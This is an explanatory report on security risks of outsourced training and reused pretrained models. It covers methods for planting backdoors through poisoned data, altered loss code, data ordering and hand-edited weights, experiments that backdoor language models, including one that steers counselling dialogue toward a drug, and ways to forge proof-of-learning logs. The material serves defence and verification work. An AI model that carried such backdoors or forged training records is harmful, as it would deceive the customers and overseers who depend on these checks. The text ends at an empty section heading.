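# Security risks of outsourced model training and reused pretrained models

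## What a customer hands over when someone else trains the model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Training a large model takes specialised processors, engineers who can keep them running, and more data than most organisations own, so a bank or hospital that wants its own model will often rely on others for part of the work. It may pay a company to run the training, or it may take a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

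A customer that outsources training or reuses a pretrained model depends on work it did not see. Nobody can tell how a model will respond to every input by inspecting its billions of weights, and a test covers only the inputs the tester thought to include. Whoever controlled the data, the training run or the weights can therefore leave behaviour in the model that ordinary testing does not reveal.

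Paid outsourcing of model training goes by several names. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) uses "machine learning as a service" for a service that trains models for customers who lack the skills or computing power. Cloud companies also use that name when they sell predictions from finished models, so "training-as-a-service" is more exact. It means any arrangement in which an outside provider runs all or part of a customer's model training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "Fine-Tuning-as-a-Service" for the variety now common with language models. In all of these, the customer wants the model, and the provider trains it or supplies the pretrained model.

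### Hidden behaviour, stolen data and short measure

Most of the research concerns hidden behaviour. The example below uses invented numbers to explain the main terms. A customer pays for a model that reads road signs, but the attacker has trained it to classify a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign. This hidden behaviour is the backdoor, and the sticky note is the trigger, the input property that activates it. The customer tests the model on 1,000 ordinary photographs and gets 960 right answers, so its clean accuracy, or accuracy on inputs without the trigger, is 96%. The attacker tests it on photographs of 200 stop signs with notes on them, and the model classifies 194 as speed-limit signs. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, is therefore 97%.

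An honestly trained model might also score 96% on the customer's photographs, since none of them shows a sticky note, so Gao and colleagues argue that accuracy on test samples cannot distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Photographs of signs with sticky notes would expose the backdoor, but the customer has no reason to test for sticky notes over anything else that might appear on a sign. The BadNets experiments of 2017 demonstrated this kind of attack on road signs. In language models, a trigger can be a rare phrase. Li and colleagues describe newer triggers that consist of a topic, a long template or a change of language. A search for odd words would miss these.

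One way to install a backdoor is poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data, or the weights of a model that others will build on, to change how the final model behaves. Usage of the term varies, and Gao and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" mainly for attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, which a customer would notice. A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and computes a small distortion of a particular input that fools the model. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose any convenient trigger and use it on any input.

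Theft of the customer's data is a separate harm. On ordinary hardware, the machine that does the training must hold the data in readable form, so whoever runs the machine can copy it. In *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises that the customer's data never leaves its "secure, governed environment", but the customer cannot confirm this. For some tuning jobs, Google lets customers encrypt stored files under their own key. This protects the files at rest, but the training software still has to decrypt them.

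A provider may also do less than the customer paid for. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say an untrusted provider could quietly downgrade the service, as well as plant biases and backdoors. The provider could run fewer training steps or answer requests from a cheaper model. The motive is money, and the provider need not intend to harm the model's users, but the customer may find it hard to tell a shortened training run from a full run on mediocre data.

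A customer needs separate checks for whether the provider carried out the training as agreed and whether the dataset stayed secret, because proof of one is not evidence of the other.

### From the data to the later copies

The pipeline starts with data. Some of it is the customer's own; much of it, for large models, comes from strangers. Gao and colleagues give the case of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on web pages with which at least three users of the discussion site Reddit had interacted. Another model can also write the data. In the distillation service that Google sets out in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, a large "teacher" model answers the customer's prompts and a smaller "student" trains on the answers. The teacher's supplier thereby becomes a supplier of training data. (Google saves the teacher's answers to the customer's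 storage, so the customer can at least read them.)

Customers often get a pretrained model from a model hub, a public download site such as Hugging Face. Gao and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can put a backdoored model there. The attacker can train one from scratch and advertise it, or download a popular clean model, retrain it on crafted data and redistribute the altered version.

Training code includes the script written for the job, the framework it uses, such as TensorFlow, and the third-party packages the framework depends on, which few users could audit. Gao and colleagues judge that an attack through this code could affect the most victims and requires the least of the attacker, who needs no access to the data or the model's design.

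During the training run, the processors work through the data, usually in several complete passes, or epochs, and save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Logs record the settings, the error at each stage and any faults. The customer supplies data and settings and receives a result, but Jin and colleagues object that nothing the customer receives links that result to the computation the provider performed.

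The provider returns either a set of weight files or an endpoint, a network address where the customer's software sends inputs and gets answers. With an endpoint, the customer still depends on the provider after training ends. As Jin and colleagues point out, a provider that trained the model faithfully can still misbehave when it answers requests.

Last, people copy models. Much fine-tuning now uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter. Adapters are small enough to share easily, and Li and colleagues describe open sharing of them as commonplace. Someone who merges a stranger's adapter into a sound model takes on whatever the adapter contains, even if the attacker never had access to that model's training.

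### Four ways to divide the work

The customer keeps the most control when it rents machines and runs its own code on them. It chooses the data, writes the training script and takes the weights away. The cloud company still owns the hardware and the software layer underneath. Jin and colleagues model a hostile cloud as an attacker who controls everything outside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. Without a TEE, the customer is trusting the operator with the data, the script and the weights.

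In a managed job that returns weights, the customer gives up control of the training code and the training run. In Google's service for open models, for example, the customer picks a base model from a list that includes versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, and uploads a file of examples. The customer also chooses the number of epochs and whether to train all the weights or only an adapter. Google runs its own training software and writes the resulting weight files, up to ten checkpoints, to the customer's cloud storage. The customer can then export them and run them elsewhere.

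*Tinker*, a service from the American AI company Thinking Machines, falls between these two. The customer writes the training loop, including the rule that scores the model's errors, and runs it on an ordinary computer. Each step of the loop sends data to the company's processors, which compute adjustments to the weights and apply them. The customer can download the weights at the end. The company promises to do "the exact computation you specified", but the loop cannot check that it did.

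A customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface also gives up access to the weights. Under Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads examples (Google recommends at least 100 to 500) and may set three numbers: the epochs, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the size of each adjustment. The customer receives training metrics, a model identifier and endpoints for the final model and intermediate checkpoints. Amazon's Bedrock service works similarly for closed models. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Bedrock trains a separate copy of the base model that only that customer can access. The customer can query this copy but does not receive its weights. Gao and colleagues, in 2020, had in mind a customer who at least designed the model's architecture before sending it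 out for training, whereas customers of these services choose from the models and settings the provider offers.

In the remaining arrangement, the customer downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it, so the customer sees all of its own training run but none of the earlier one. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) attributes the growing demand for such open-weight models to cost and the freedom to adapt them on private data and run them on infrastructure the customer controls. Strictly speaking, this is not training-as-a-service, since no provider trains a model to the customer's order, but someone else still did most of the training.

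The table shows who controls each part and who can inspect it. A party "can inspect" a part if it has the technical means to look, whether or not the contract permits it. The entries apply to machines without a trusted execution environment (TEE).

| Arrangement | Data | Training code | Weights | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines, customer's own code | Control: customer. Inspect: customer and provider. | Control: customer. Inspect: customer and provider. | Control: customer. Inspect: customer and provider. | Control: customer for the training log, provider for the machine's log. Inspect: provider both, customer its own. |
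| Managed job that returns weights | Control: customer chooses, provider feeds it to the run. Inspect: customer and provider. | Control: provider, apart from a few settings. Inspect: provider. | Control: provider until delivery, then customer. Inspect: customer and provider. | Control: provider. Inspect: provider; customer sees what the provider releases. |
| Fine-tuning behind an interface | Control: customer chooses, provider feeds it to the run. Inspect: customer and provider. | Control: provider, apart from a few settings. Inspect: provider. | Control: provider. Inspect: provider; customer sees only outputs. | Control: provider. Inspect: provider; customer sees selected metrics. |
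| Downloaded pretrained model, fine-tuned by the customer | Original data: provider controls and inspects. Fine-tuning data: customer controls and inspects. | Original code: provider controls and inspects. Fine-tuning code: customer controls and inspects. | Control: provider before release, customer after download. Inspect: anyone who downloads them. | Original run: provider controls and inspects. Fine-tuning run: customer controls and inspects. |

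In the table, "control" means control in the ordinary course of business. A dishonest operator of rented machines could also alter what it can read, but it would have to break into the customer's running software, whereas the provider of a managed job would only have to change its own software.

Real projects often combine rows of the table. For example, Google's managed service accepts a Hugging Face checkpoint as a starting point if its architecture matches a supported model, and a customer who uses that option depends on two outside parties at once. Jin and colleagues note that access to the weights makes verification strictly easier, and a customer who has the files can also give them to a third party to examine. A customer who has only an endpoint can just send inputs and look at the outputs.

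### Services that opened and closed in 2026

The interface arrangement changed most this year. Jin and colleagues report that OpenAI's customers had fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 the service stopped accepting organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will work only as long as their base models do. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI shuts down both base models.

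Microsoft sells some of the same models but is phasing them out more slowly. As of June 2026, its schedule was to end training on GPT-4.1 no earlier than 14 April 2027 and to keep fine-tuned versions running until 14 October 2027. In February, it announced on its blog that it had also extended training on the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

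Google, by contrast, has expanded fine-tuning. It made fine-tuning of its Gemini 3 models generally available on 19 October 2026 and added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Amazon Bedrock offers fine-tuning for few closed models from other companies. At the end of July, the only Anthropic model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* was Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

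In March, AWS also extended managed fine-tuning to more versions of the open-weight models Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). In July, Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, with full weights on Hugging Face and fine-tuning on Tinker.

These timetables affect security as well as convenience. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, a customer can no longer start a fine-tuning job on a Bedrock model once AWS has moved it to "Legacy" status, although existing deployments keep running for a time. OpenAI's customers will be in the same position from 6 January. A customer who doubts an old job then cannot rerun it to compare the results, and if the provider never released the weights, the customer cannot examine those either.

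## How a dishonest trainer plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard description of this attack. The customer designs the network, including the number and size of its layers, and sends the design and a training dataset to the trainer, who sends back weights. Because the customer does not fully trust the trainer, it measures the model's accuracy on labelled examples that it has kept to itself (the validation set). It accepts the model if the accuracy reaches a threshold, a*. The customer might take a* from a contract, its knowledge of the task, or the score of a simpler model that it trained in-house.

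If the customer fixes the network's design, the trainer can't use the crudest backdoor, a second small network that detects the trigger and overrides the main network's answer. The customer would easily notice the extra parts, as the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* points out, so the trainer has to produce the same behaviour through the weights alone. The trainer is otherwise unrestricted, and can add training examples, change the training settings or write the weights by hand.

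This account applies to a provider that gives the customer the model's weights. A provider that keeps the model and serves it through an endpoint doesn't need a backdoor because, as Jin and colleagues note, it can alter individual answers before the customer receives them.

### What the acceptance test measures

M is the model that honest training would have produced, M′ is the model the trainer returns, and V is the customer's validation set. The attacker wants M′ to meet two conditions.

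Accuracy condition: accuracy of M′ on V ≥ a*

Trigger condition: for every input x that contains the trigger, M′(x) = l(x), where l(x) ≠ M(x)

Here l(x) is the attacker's label for x. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific label in advance, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label.

The acceptance test measures only the first condition. If V contains no triggered inputs, M and M′ can get identical scores, as in the example of sticky notes on road signs. Raising a* does not help, because it makes the test harder for both models equally. The attacker does not need to see V either. It only has to do what the customer is paying for, which is to train a model that does well on ordinary inputs.

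A trigger might still turn up in V by accident, but this is unlikely to help the customer. Suppose, for illustration, that the trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary input per million, and the customer tests 10,000 inputs. The probability that at least one contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. For an even chance of including one, the customer would need roughly 693,000 inputs. Even if the trigger does appear, a single wrong answer among 10,000 lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. If the true accuracy is 96%, the score typically varies by about 0.2 points depending on which 10,000 inputs the customer chose, so the extra error would not be noticeable. The customer would also have no reason to treat that error differently from the other 400.

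### Poisoned examples

Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images and added a trigger, either one bright pixel or a small pattern of them, to the bottom right corner of each copy. They then gave the copies the attacker's labels and trained the network on the enlarged dataset. They had checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary image, so the trigger could not occur by chance.

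In one series of attacks, Gu and colleagues trained networks to read triggered images of one digit as another particular digit. They tried all 90 pairs, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They then trained a network on a harder task, which was to read every triggered digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4. This network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the honest network's 0.50%, so a customer comparing validation scores would have had no reason to reject it. On triggered images, it failed to give the attacker's label only 0.56% of the time.

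The attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but also raised the error on clean images. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to change the batch size or learning rate, which a trainer is free to do, to get training to converge.

A more realistic test used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. The network had to find the signs in each photograph and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The training procedure was the same as before, with software pasting the trigger onto the signs.

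| | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean images | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | not applicable | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

All three triggers worked on more than 90% of stop signs, but a customer with an accuracy threshold a* of 89% would reject the bomb model and accept the yellow-square and flower models. The models also lost accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class the attacker wanted stop signs mistaken for, which the averages don't show. The bomb model lost 12 points on this class, and a customer that set a separate threshold for each class might have noticed. That test would detect a side effect of a clumsy attack, though, and the attacks on the digit classifier had almost no such side effect.

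Gu and colleagues put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The backdoored model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph can't give a success rate for real roads, but it shows that a backdoor learned from squares pasted into images can respond to a physical object.

In an untargeted version of the attack, the yellow square was meant to make the model misread any sign. The backdoored model's accuracy was 86.4% on clean images and 1.3% on images with the square. An honestly trained model scored 90.0% and 82.0%, so covering part of a sign accounts for only a small part of the drop.

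Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign models that became active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons still responded to it after retraining on Swedish signs. They could find these neurons because they knew the trigger and could compare images with and without it. A customer can't make this comparison because they have only images without the trigger.

Poisoning leaves plain evidence in the training data, which contains copies of images with the same odd mark and the wrong label. It may also leave evidence in the log, because a larger dataset means more batches in each pass. But the trainer controls both the data and the log. Jin and colleagues describe an employee of the provider who adds the poisoned examples before the run and deletes them afterwards. The customer's own copy of the dataset remains clean throughout, so the customer can't use it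 to check what data the provider trained on.

### Altered loss code

A trainer can also leave the dataset alone and change the program. Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which measures the model's errors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, rewrote the code that computes this number. For a batch of examples, their version makes temporary copies with the trigger and the attacker's labels, computes the loss on those as well, and returns a weighted sum:

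total loss = α₀ × loss on the ordinary examples + α₁ × loss on the triggered copies

The rest of the program minimizes this total like any other loss, so the model learns both tasks. The tasks conflict because they require different labels for triggered inputs, and a bad choice of α₀ and α₁ would make the model perform poorly on one of them. The altered code therefore calculates α₀ and α₁ during training, based on the changes each task would make to the model's weights.

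Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because whoever wrote the code never has to see the customer's data, the training run or the finished model. An honest trainer that installed a tampered library would produce a backdoored model without knowing it. The attack is even easier for a dishonest trainer, who can watch the run and correct the balance directly.

They tested the code on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training from scratch gave 65.3% accuracy with or without the backdoor, and the backdoored model classified 99% of images with a nine-pixel trigger as "hen", the label they had picked at random. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model whose accuracy was 69.1%. Adding a backdoor with a single-pixel trigger reduced accuracy to 68.9%, and adding one triggered by a toy reduced it to 68.7%. Both backdoors again succeeded 99% of the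 time.

In another experiment, a backdoor switched a model from counting the faces in a photograph to identifying four chosen people when a particular pixel was dark. The model identified them correctly 62% of the time, compared with 4% for the model without the backdoor, and its accuracy at counting fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%. Another model sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and its trigger was the name of the director Ed Wood. Of the reviews that mentioned him, the model labeled 98% positive, up from 53% without the backdoor, while its overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%.

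An acceptance test is more likely to expose the backdoor in the film-review example, because ordinary reviewers mention Ed Wood and the trigger can therefore occur in a validation set. It did occur in a few of the test reviews, but too few to affect the score. An attacker who chooses a trigger from everyday language has a higher chance of being discovered, but other people will activate the backdoor without anyone having to tamper with the input.

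This attack leaves no trace in the dataset, but a careful reader could find it in the source code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted that in 2020 the automatic tests of three popular machine-learning libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The attack also takes extra time and memory. For each attacked batch, the processors must run the model one extra time and compute how its weights should change two extra times. A log would record the slowdown, but to recognize it, the customer would need to know how long an honest run takes on the same hardware with the same settings. The attacker can also reduce the slowdown. A version that attacked only one batch in ten avoided most of the extra work and lowered accuracy on the reviews by about 0.3 points.

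As a defence, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph, the record of operations that leads from an input to its loss. An expert examines and signs the graph of the honest program, and the training software compares the actual graph with the signed one at every step. They assume that the attacker controls only the loss code. A dishonest trainer controls the whole machine and could skip the comparison or report a false result. The check therefore protects an honest trainer from a malicious library better than it protects a customer from a dishonest trainer.

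### Genuine data in a chosen order

Training software normally shuffles the examples and feeds them to the model in small batches. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) investigates what an attacker can do by controlling only this step, without changing any examples or labels.

Order matters because each batch acts on weights that earlier batches have already changed. Take two batches, A and B, with starting weights w and step size η. Let g be a batch's gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and let H describe how that gradient changes as the weights move. If the software processes A and then B, the weights end up at approximately

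w − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

If B comes first, the last term becomes η² H_A g_B and the middle term stays the same. The last term is much smaller, and under random shuffling its effects have no consistent direction. But an attacker who picks the order can make them work against learning over many steps.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, putting whole batches in a bad order reduced a network's test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Sorting the individual images into new batches reduced it to 31% at best. On a set of news articles, reordering whole batches made almost no difference. When this sabotage works, the model fails the accuracy condition, so the customer's test would catch it.

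To plant a backdoor, Shumailov and colleagues also chose the images in some of the batches. The attacker calculates how a batch of triggered, mislabelled images would change the weights, then searches the genuine dataset for ordinary images that together would change them in nearly the same way, and trains the model on those. The model learns approximately what it would have learned from the poisoned batch, although no triggered image is used in training. Most models picked up the backdoor after three to five such batches.

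This method's success depended heavily on the trigger. With a flag-like pattern spread over the whole image, batches of 32 and full access to the model, the attack succeeded on an average of 91% of triggered images (with a standard deviation of 13 points across target labels). With batches of 128, the average was 69%. A trigger made of nine white lines succeeded at best 34% of the time, while an unattacked model gave the target label about 10% of the time. Ordinary poisoning in the same experiment succeeded more than 99% of the time. Shumailov and colleagues say that an attacker with access to the model does almost as well as with altered data, but their figures support this only for the flag pattern in small batches, not for the white lines. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 79.6% with honest training to 78.5%.

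Reordering the training data is a weaker way to plant a backdoor than poisoning it and needs a conspicuous trigger, so a trainer who can poison the data freely would have little use for it. It becomes attractive once the customer has fixed the dataset, for example with a published cryptographic hash, because the hash will still match and an inspector will find no wrong labels. The attacker need not be the trainer, since Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk and the software that manages distributed storage as places where someone could change the order.

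Evidence of the attack would be in the record of which examples went into which batch, if the trainer keeps one. The backdoor attack can use some images too often and leave others out, so counting them might expose it. Pure reordering uses every image exactly once, so only the order can be checked. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. A customer could, for instance, supply the starting number for the random shuffle and work out the correct order, but would still need some assurance that the trainer had followed it.

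### Edited weights

The trainer can even run the whole job honestly and then tamper with the result. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) shows how to write a backdoor directly into the weights of a finished model. A trained network contains many neurons it can do without. The attacker finds some of these, changes their weights so that they respond strongly to the trigger and weakly to anything else, and strengthens their connection to the output for the attacker's chosen label. The attacker keeps the new values within the range of the network's other weights.

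Hong and colleagues tested this attack on four image datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces) and four network architectures. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every backdoored model they reported, and clean accuracy fell by no more than about three percentage points. The attacker needed 50 to 250 sample images and no access to the original training data. Editing took a few minutes for the simpler networks and an hour for the face-recognition model.

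The method was less flexible on deep networks. For the two deepest, Hong and colleagues report results for only one of the four kinds of trigger, a watermark, which they first had to adjust to suit the network. The attacker therefore could not just choose a trigger such as a sticky note and train the network to respond to it, as the trainer in *BadNets* could.

Editing the weights after training leaves less evidence than any of the other methods. The dataset and code are clean, and the log is an accurate record of an honest run. The only discrepancy is between the weights at the end of that run and the weights the customer receives. Someone could find it by repeating the last part of the training. A hash of the delivered file would not reveal the edit if the trainer computed the hash afterward.

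The weights alone do not reveal the attack either. Hong and colleagues found in a statistical analysis that a defender would have difficulty telling the edited models from clean ones. They compare the customer to a company that orders a program and receives only the compiled version, which no automatic tool can certify as free of hidden functions. They doubt that any test could find every backdoor in an arbitrary network, a question theorists have also studied formally. Hong and colleagues suggest instead requiring the trainer to prove that it carried out the training the customer specified.

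### Current language models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers that are small by today's standards. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the attack on a recent language model. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe that chooses from a list of permitted answers, such as which team should handle a support ticket. To control the training, Wang and colleagues used NanoJev, an open model of the same type derived from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model with about 600 million weights. They took the role of a malicious provider that trains the model and publishes it for others to download.

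The attacker wanted the model to send any ticket that contained a trigger to the billing team. The two triggers were the meaningless word "cf" and the name "james bond". Wang and colleagues added 50 or 100 mislabelled records containing a trigger to 1,000 clean training records. They tested supervised training, in which the model learns directly from the labels, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and receives a score for each. In reinforcement learning, the attacker scored "billing" as correct whenever a trigger was present.

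| Training method | Poison rate | Success with "cf" | Success with "james bond" | Clean accuracy ("cf" / "james bond") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 92.3% / 92.6% |
| Supervised | 10% | 92.9% | 100.0% | 90.4% / 90.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5% | 82.8% | 98.2% | 92.5% / 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 91.7% / 93.2% |

Before this training, the model's clean accuracy was 84.0%, and all eight backdoored versions scored higher. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to fine-tuning on relevant tasks and warn that it could encourage companies to adopt the model. A customer that set a* to the original model's score would accept all eight versions. The comparison does not show how much the backdoor itself reduced accuracy, because the published results include no model fine-tuned on the clean records alone. The test also used only 75 support-routing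 tickets.

The attack would be easier to spot than the poison rate suggests, at least for someone who could read the training data. To stop the trigger from affecting other tasks, Wang and colleagues added another 125 records that contained it and had correct labels. At a nominal rate of 5%, 175 of the 1,175 records (about 15%) therefore contained the trigger, "cf", and a count of unusual words would have found it.

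Larger models can learn a backdoor from less poisoned data. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2 (7 billion weights) on counselling conversations. The attacker wanted the model to recommend a particular antidepressant once the trigger had appeared. The models learned to do this reliably when fewer than 0.6% of the dialogue rounds were poisoned, and they seldom recommended the drug without the trigger.

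Attempts to plant a backdoor do not always succeed, however. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports attempts to install several kinds of backdoor in language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, and the results follow no clear pattern. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked on nearly all triggered inputs in the models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights and was strong in most of the larger ones, but it worked on only 2% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. The same Llama model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that made it comply with requests it should refuse. The affected models with 8 billion and 12 billion weights also complied with 23% to 45% of such requests when no trigger was present, so a customer that tested refusals would have noticed.

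Li and colleagues had similar difficulty reproducing an earlier attack on language-model agents. Training only a low-rank adapter did not implant the backdoor in models with 1 billion to 4 billion weights. Training all the weights did implant it, but the larger the model, the more often the malicious behaviour also appeared on ordinary inputs.

These failures offer a customer limited reassurance, because a dishonest trainer can measure clean accuracy and attack success on its own test data before delivering the model. If the backdoor is weak or activates on unintended inputs, the trainer can change the trigger or the settings and train again. The customer sees only the version that worked. The practical limit is the cost of the extra runs, which is low when fine-tuning a small model.

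## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

A dishonest provider has to depart from the training the customer ordered. Training is a calculation, so anyone with the same starting weights, examples and settings can repeat part of it and compare the results. A customer who could repeat the whole run would have little need for a provider, so most of the schemes below repeat only a sample of it.

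Repeating a sample of the run is useful only if the provider has to fix its record before it learns which part someone will repeat. The provider can commit to its weights at step 5,000, for example, by sending the customer their cryptographic hash, which is a short string computed from the file. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so the provider cannot later pass off other weights as the ones from that step.

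### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of this idea for neural networks. The method is intended to let the owner of a copied model prove that they trained it, and to let someone who outsourced the training check the result.

The trainer saves a checkpoint of the weights every k steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. It encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. To check a stretch of the run, the verifier loads the checkpoint W_t, trains for k steps on the listed batches, and compares its own result, W′_(t+k), with the trainer's next checkpoint:

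distance between W_(t+k) and W′_(t+k) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ is needed because two machines rarely produce exactly the same numbers. It has to be larger than the differences that arise when the same steps are repeated honestly, but much smaller than the distance between two models trained separately on the same data.

The verifier also needs to know where the run began. If the trainer claims to have started from random weights, the verifier runs a statistical test to check whether the values fit the claimed distribution. If the trainer started from a pretrained model, that model needs its own proof. Without these checks, a dishonest trainer could take someone else's finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that its initial weights happened to be good. A customer who fine-tunes a pretrained model therefore needs a chain of proofs back to the original random weights.

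To save work, the verifier repeats only the parts of each epoch that changed the model most. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training changes the model in small steps, while a forged log is likely to contain a large jump somewhere.

In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the scheme in order to attack it, and their settings show roughly how much computation and storage it needs. They trained an image classifier for 200 epochs of 390 steps, 78,000 steps in all, and saved the weights every 100 steps, which produces about 780 checkpoints. A verifier who repeats one 100-step stretch per epoch does 20,000 steps, about a quarter of the original work. Storing the checkpoints is manageable for a small classifier, but for a language model with 14 billion weights at two bytes each, 780 checkpoints would take up about 22 terabytes.

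### Forged proofs

A provider that had backdoored a model would want a log showing an innocent training run that ended in the same weights. Jia and colleagues argued that producing such a log would take at least as much work as honest training, but they supported this with experiments and an analysis of particular strategies, not a general proof.

Zhang and colleagues found a way to pass the check with less computation. They took the final weights and made up a training history for them, placing checkpoints at equal intervals between an invented starting point and the final weights, each within δ of the next. They then slightly altered real training images until training on them barely changed the model. When a verifier repeated the training from one checkpoint, the weights stayed close to that checkpoint and therefore within δ of the next, so the verifier accepted the result.

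The starting weights also had to look random. Zhang and colleagues drew values from the required distribution and arranged them in the same size order as the final model's weights, so that the largest value sat where the final model had its largest weight. This brought the start closer to the finish without changing the spread of values, which is what the statistical test examines. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, forged logs of 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed the check and took less time to make than the honest log of 78,000 steps.

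This forgery is less of a threat to a customer who supplied the training data. It relies on altered images, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who knows the dataset can easily detect them. In their example, two hospitals dispute who trained a model, and the verifier has never seen either hospital's data.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found weaknesses that matter more to such a customer. The group includes all seven people who proposed the original scheme. They first noted that Zhang and colleagues had assumed lenient settings. In one experiment, the repeated weights could differ by 10% after 100 steps. When Fang and colleagues made both the interval and the tolerance ten times smaller, the forgery failed. The verifier chooses these settings, so it can block that attack.

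They then showed how to forge proofs in more settings, with a fraction of the computation needed earlier and without the training data. One weakness is the rule for choosing which steps to repeat. If the verifier always repeats the steps with the largest changes, a forger can include a few large, genuine steps and hide the false ones among the small changes, which the verifier won't check. The other weakness is the fixed tolerance, δ. Rounding differences vary over a run, so a δ large enough to accept every honest step will be too loose for some of them, which lets a forger record a step that points in a different direction from the true one.

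Fang and colleagues stopped all the known attacks by making the tolerance depend on the size of the step, so that the difference between the recorded and repeated steps had to be smaller than either step. They could not prove that this would stop future attacks. Proving this would require modeling the noise in training precisely and determining whether someone who knows the final weights can find a valid path to them with little computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a proof-of-learning that withstands deliberate forgery as an unsolved problem.

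### Committing to the data and its order

A log can pass every recomputation even if the run it describes was harmful. In the data-ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues, for example, every step trains the model normally on genuine examples, so a verifier who repeats any one step will get the recorded result.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) deal with this by having the trainer commit in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the examples, so the verifier can check the log against the seed. They use "proof of training data" to mean a protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights.

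Another test needs no recomputation. Models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the batches that the log places just before it. If it doesn't, the trainer probably used other data. In experiments, the combined checks caught all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature. However, the overfitting test is better at showing that the trainer left out listed data than at finding a few unlisted examples, which may be enough to create a backdoor.

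### The same steps at several providers

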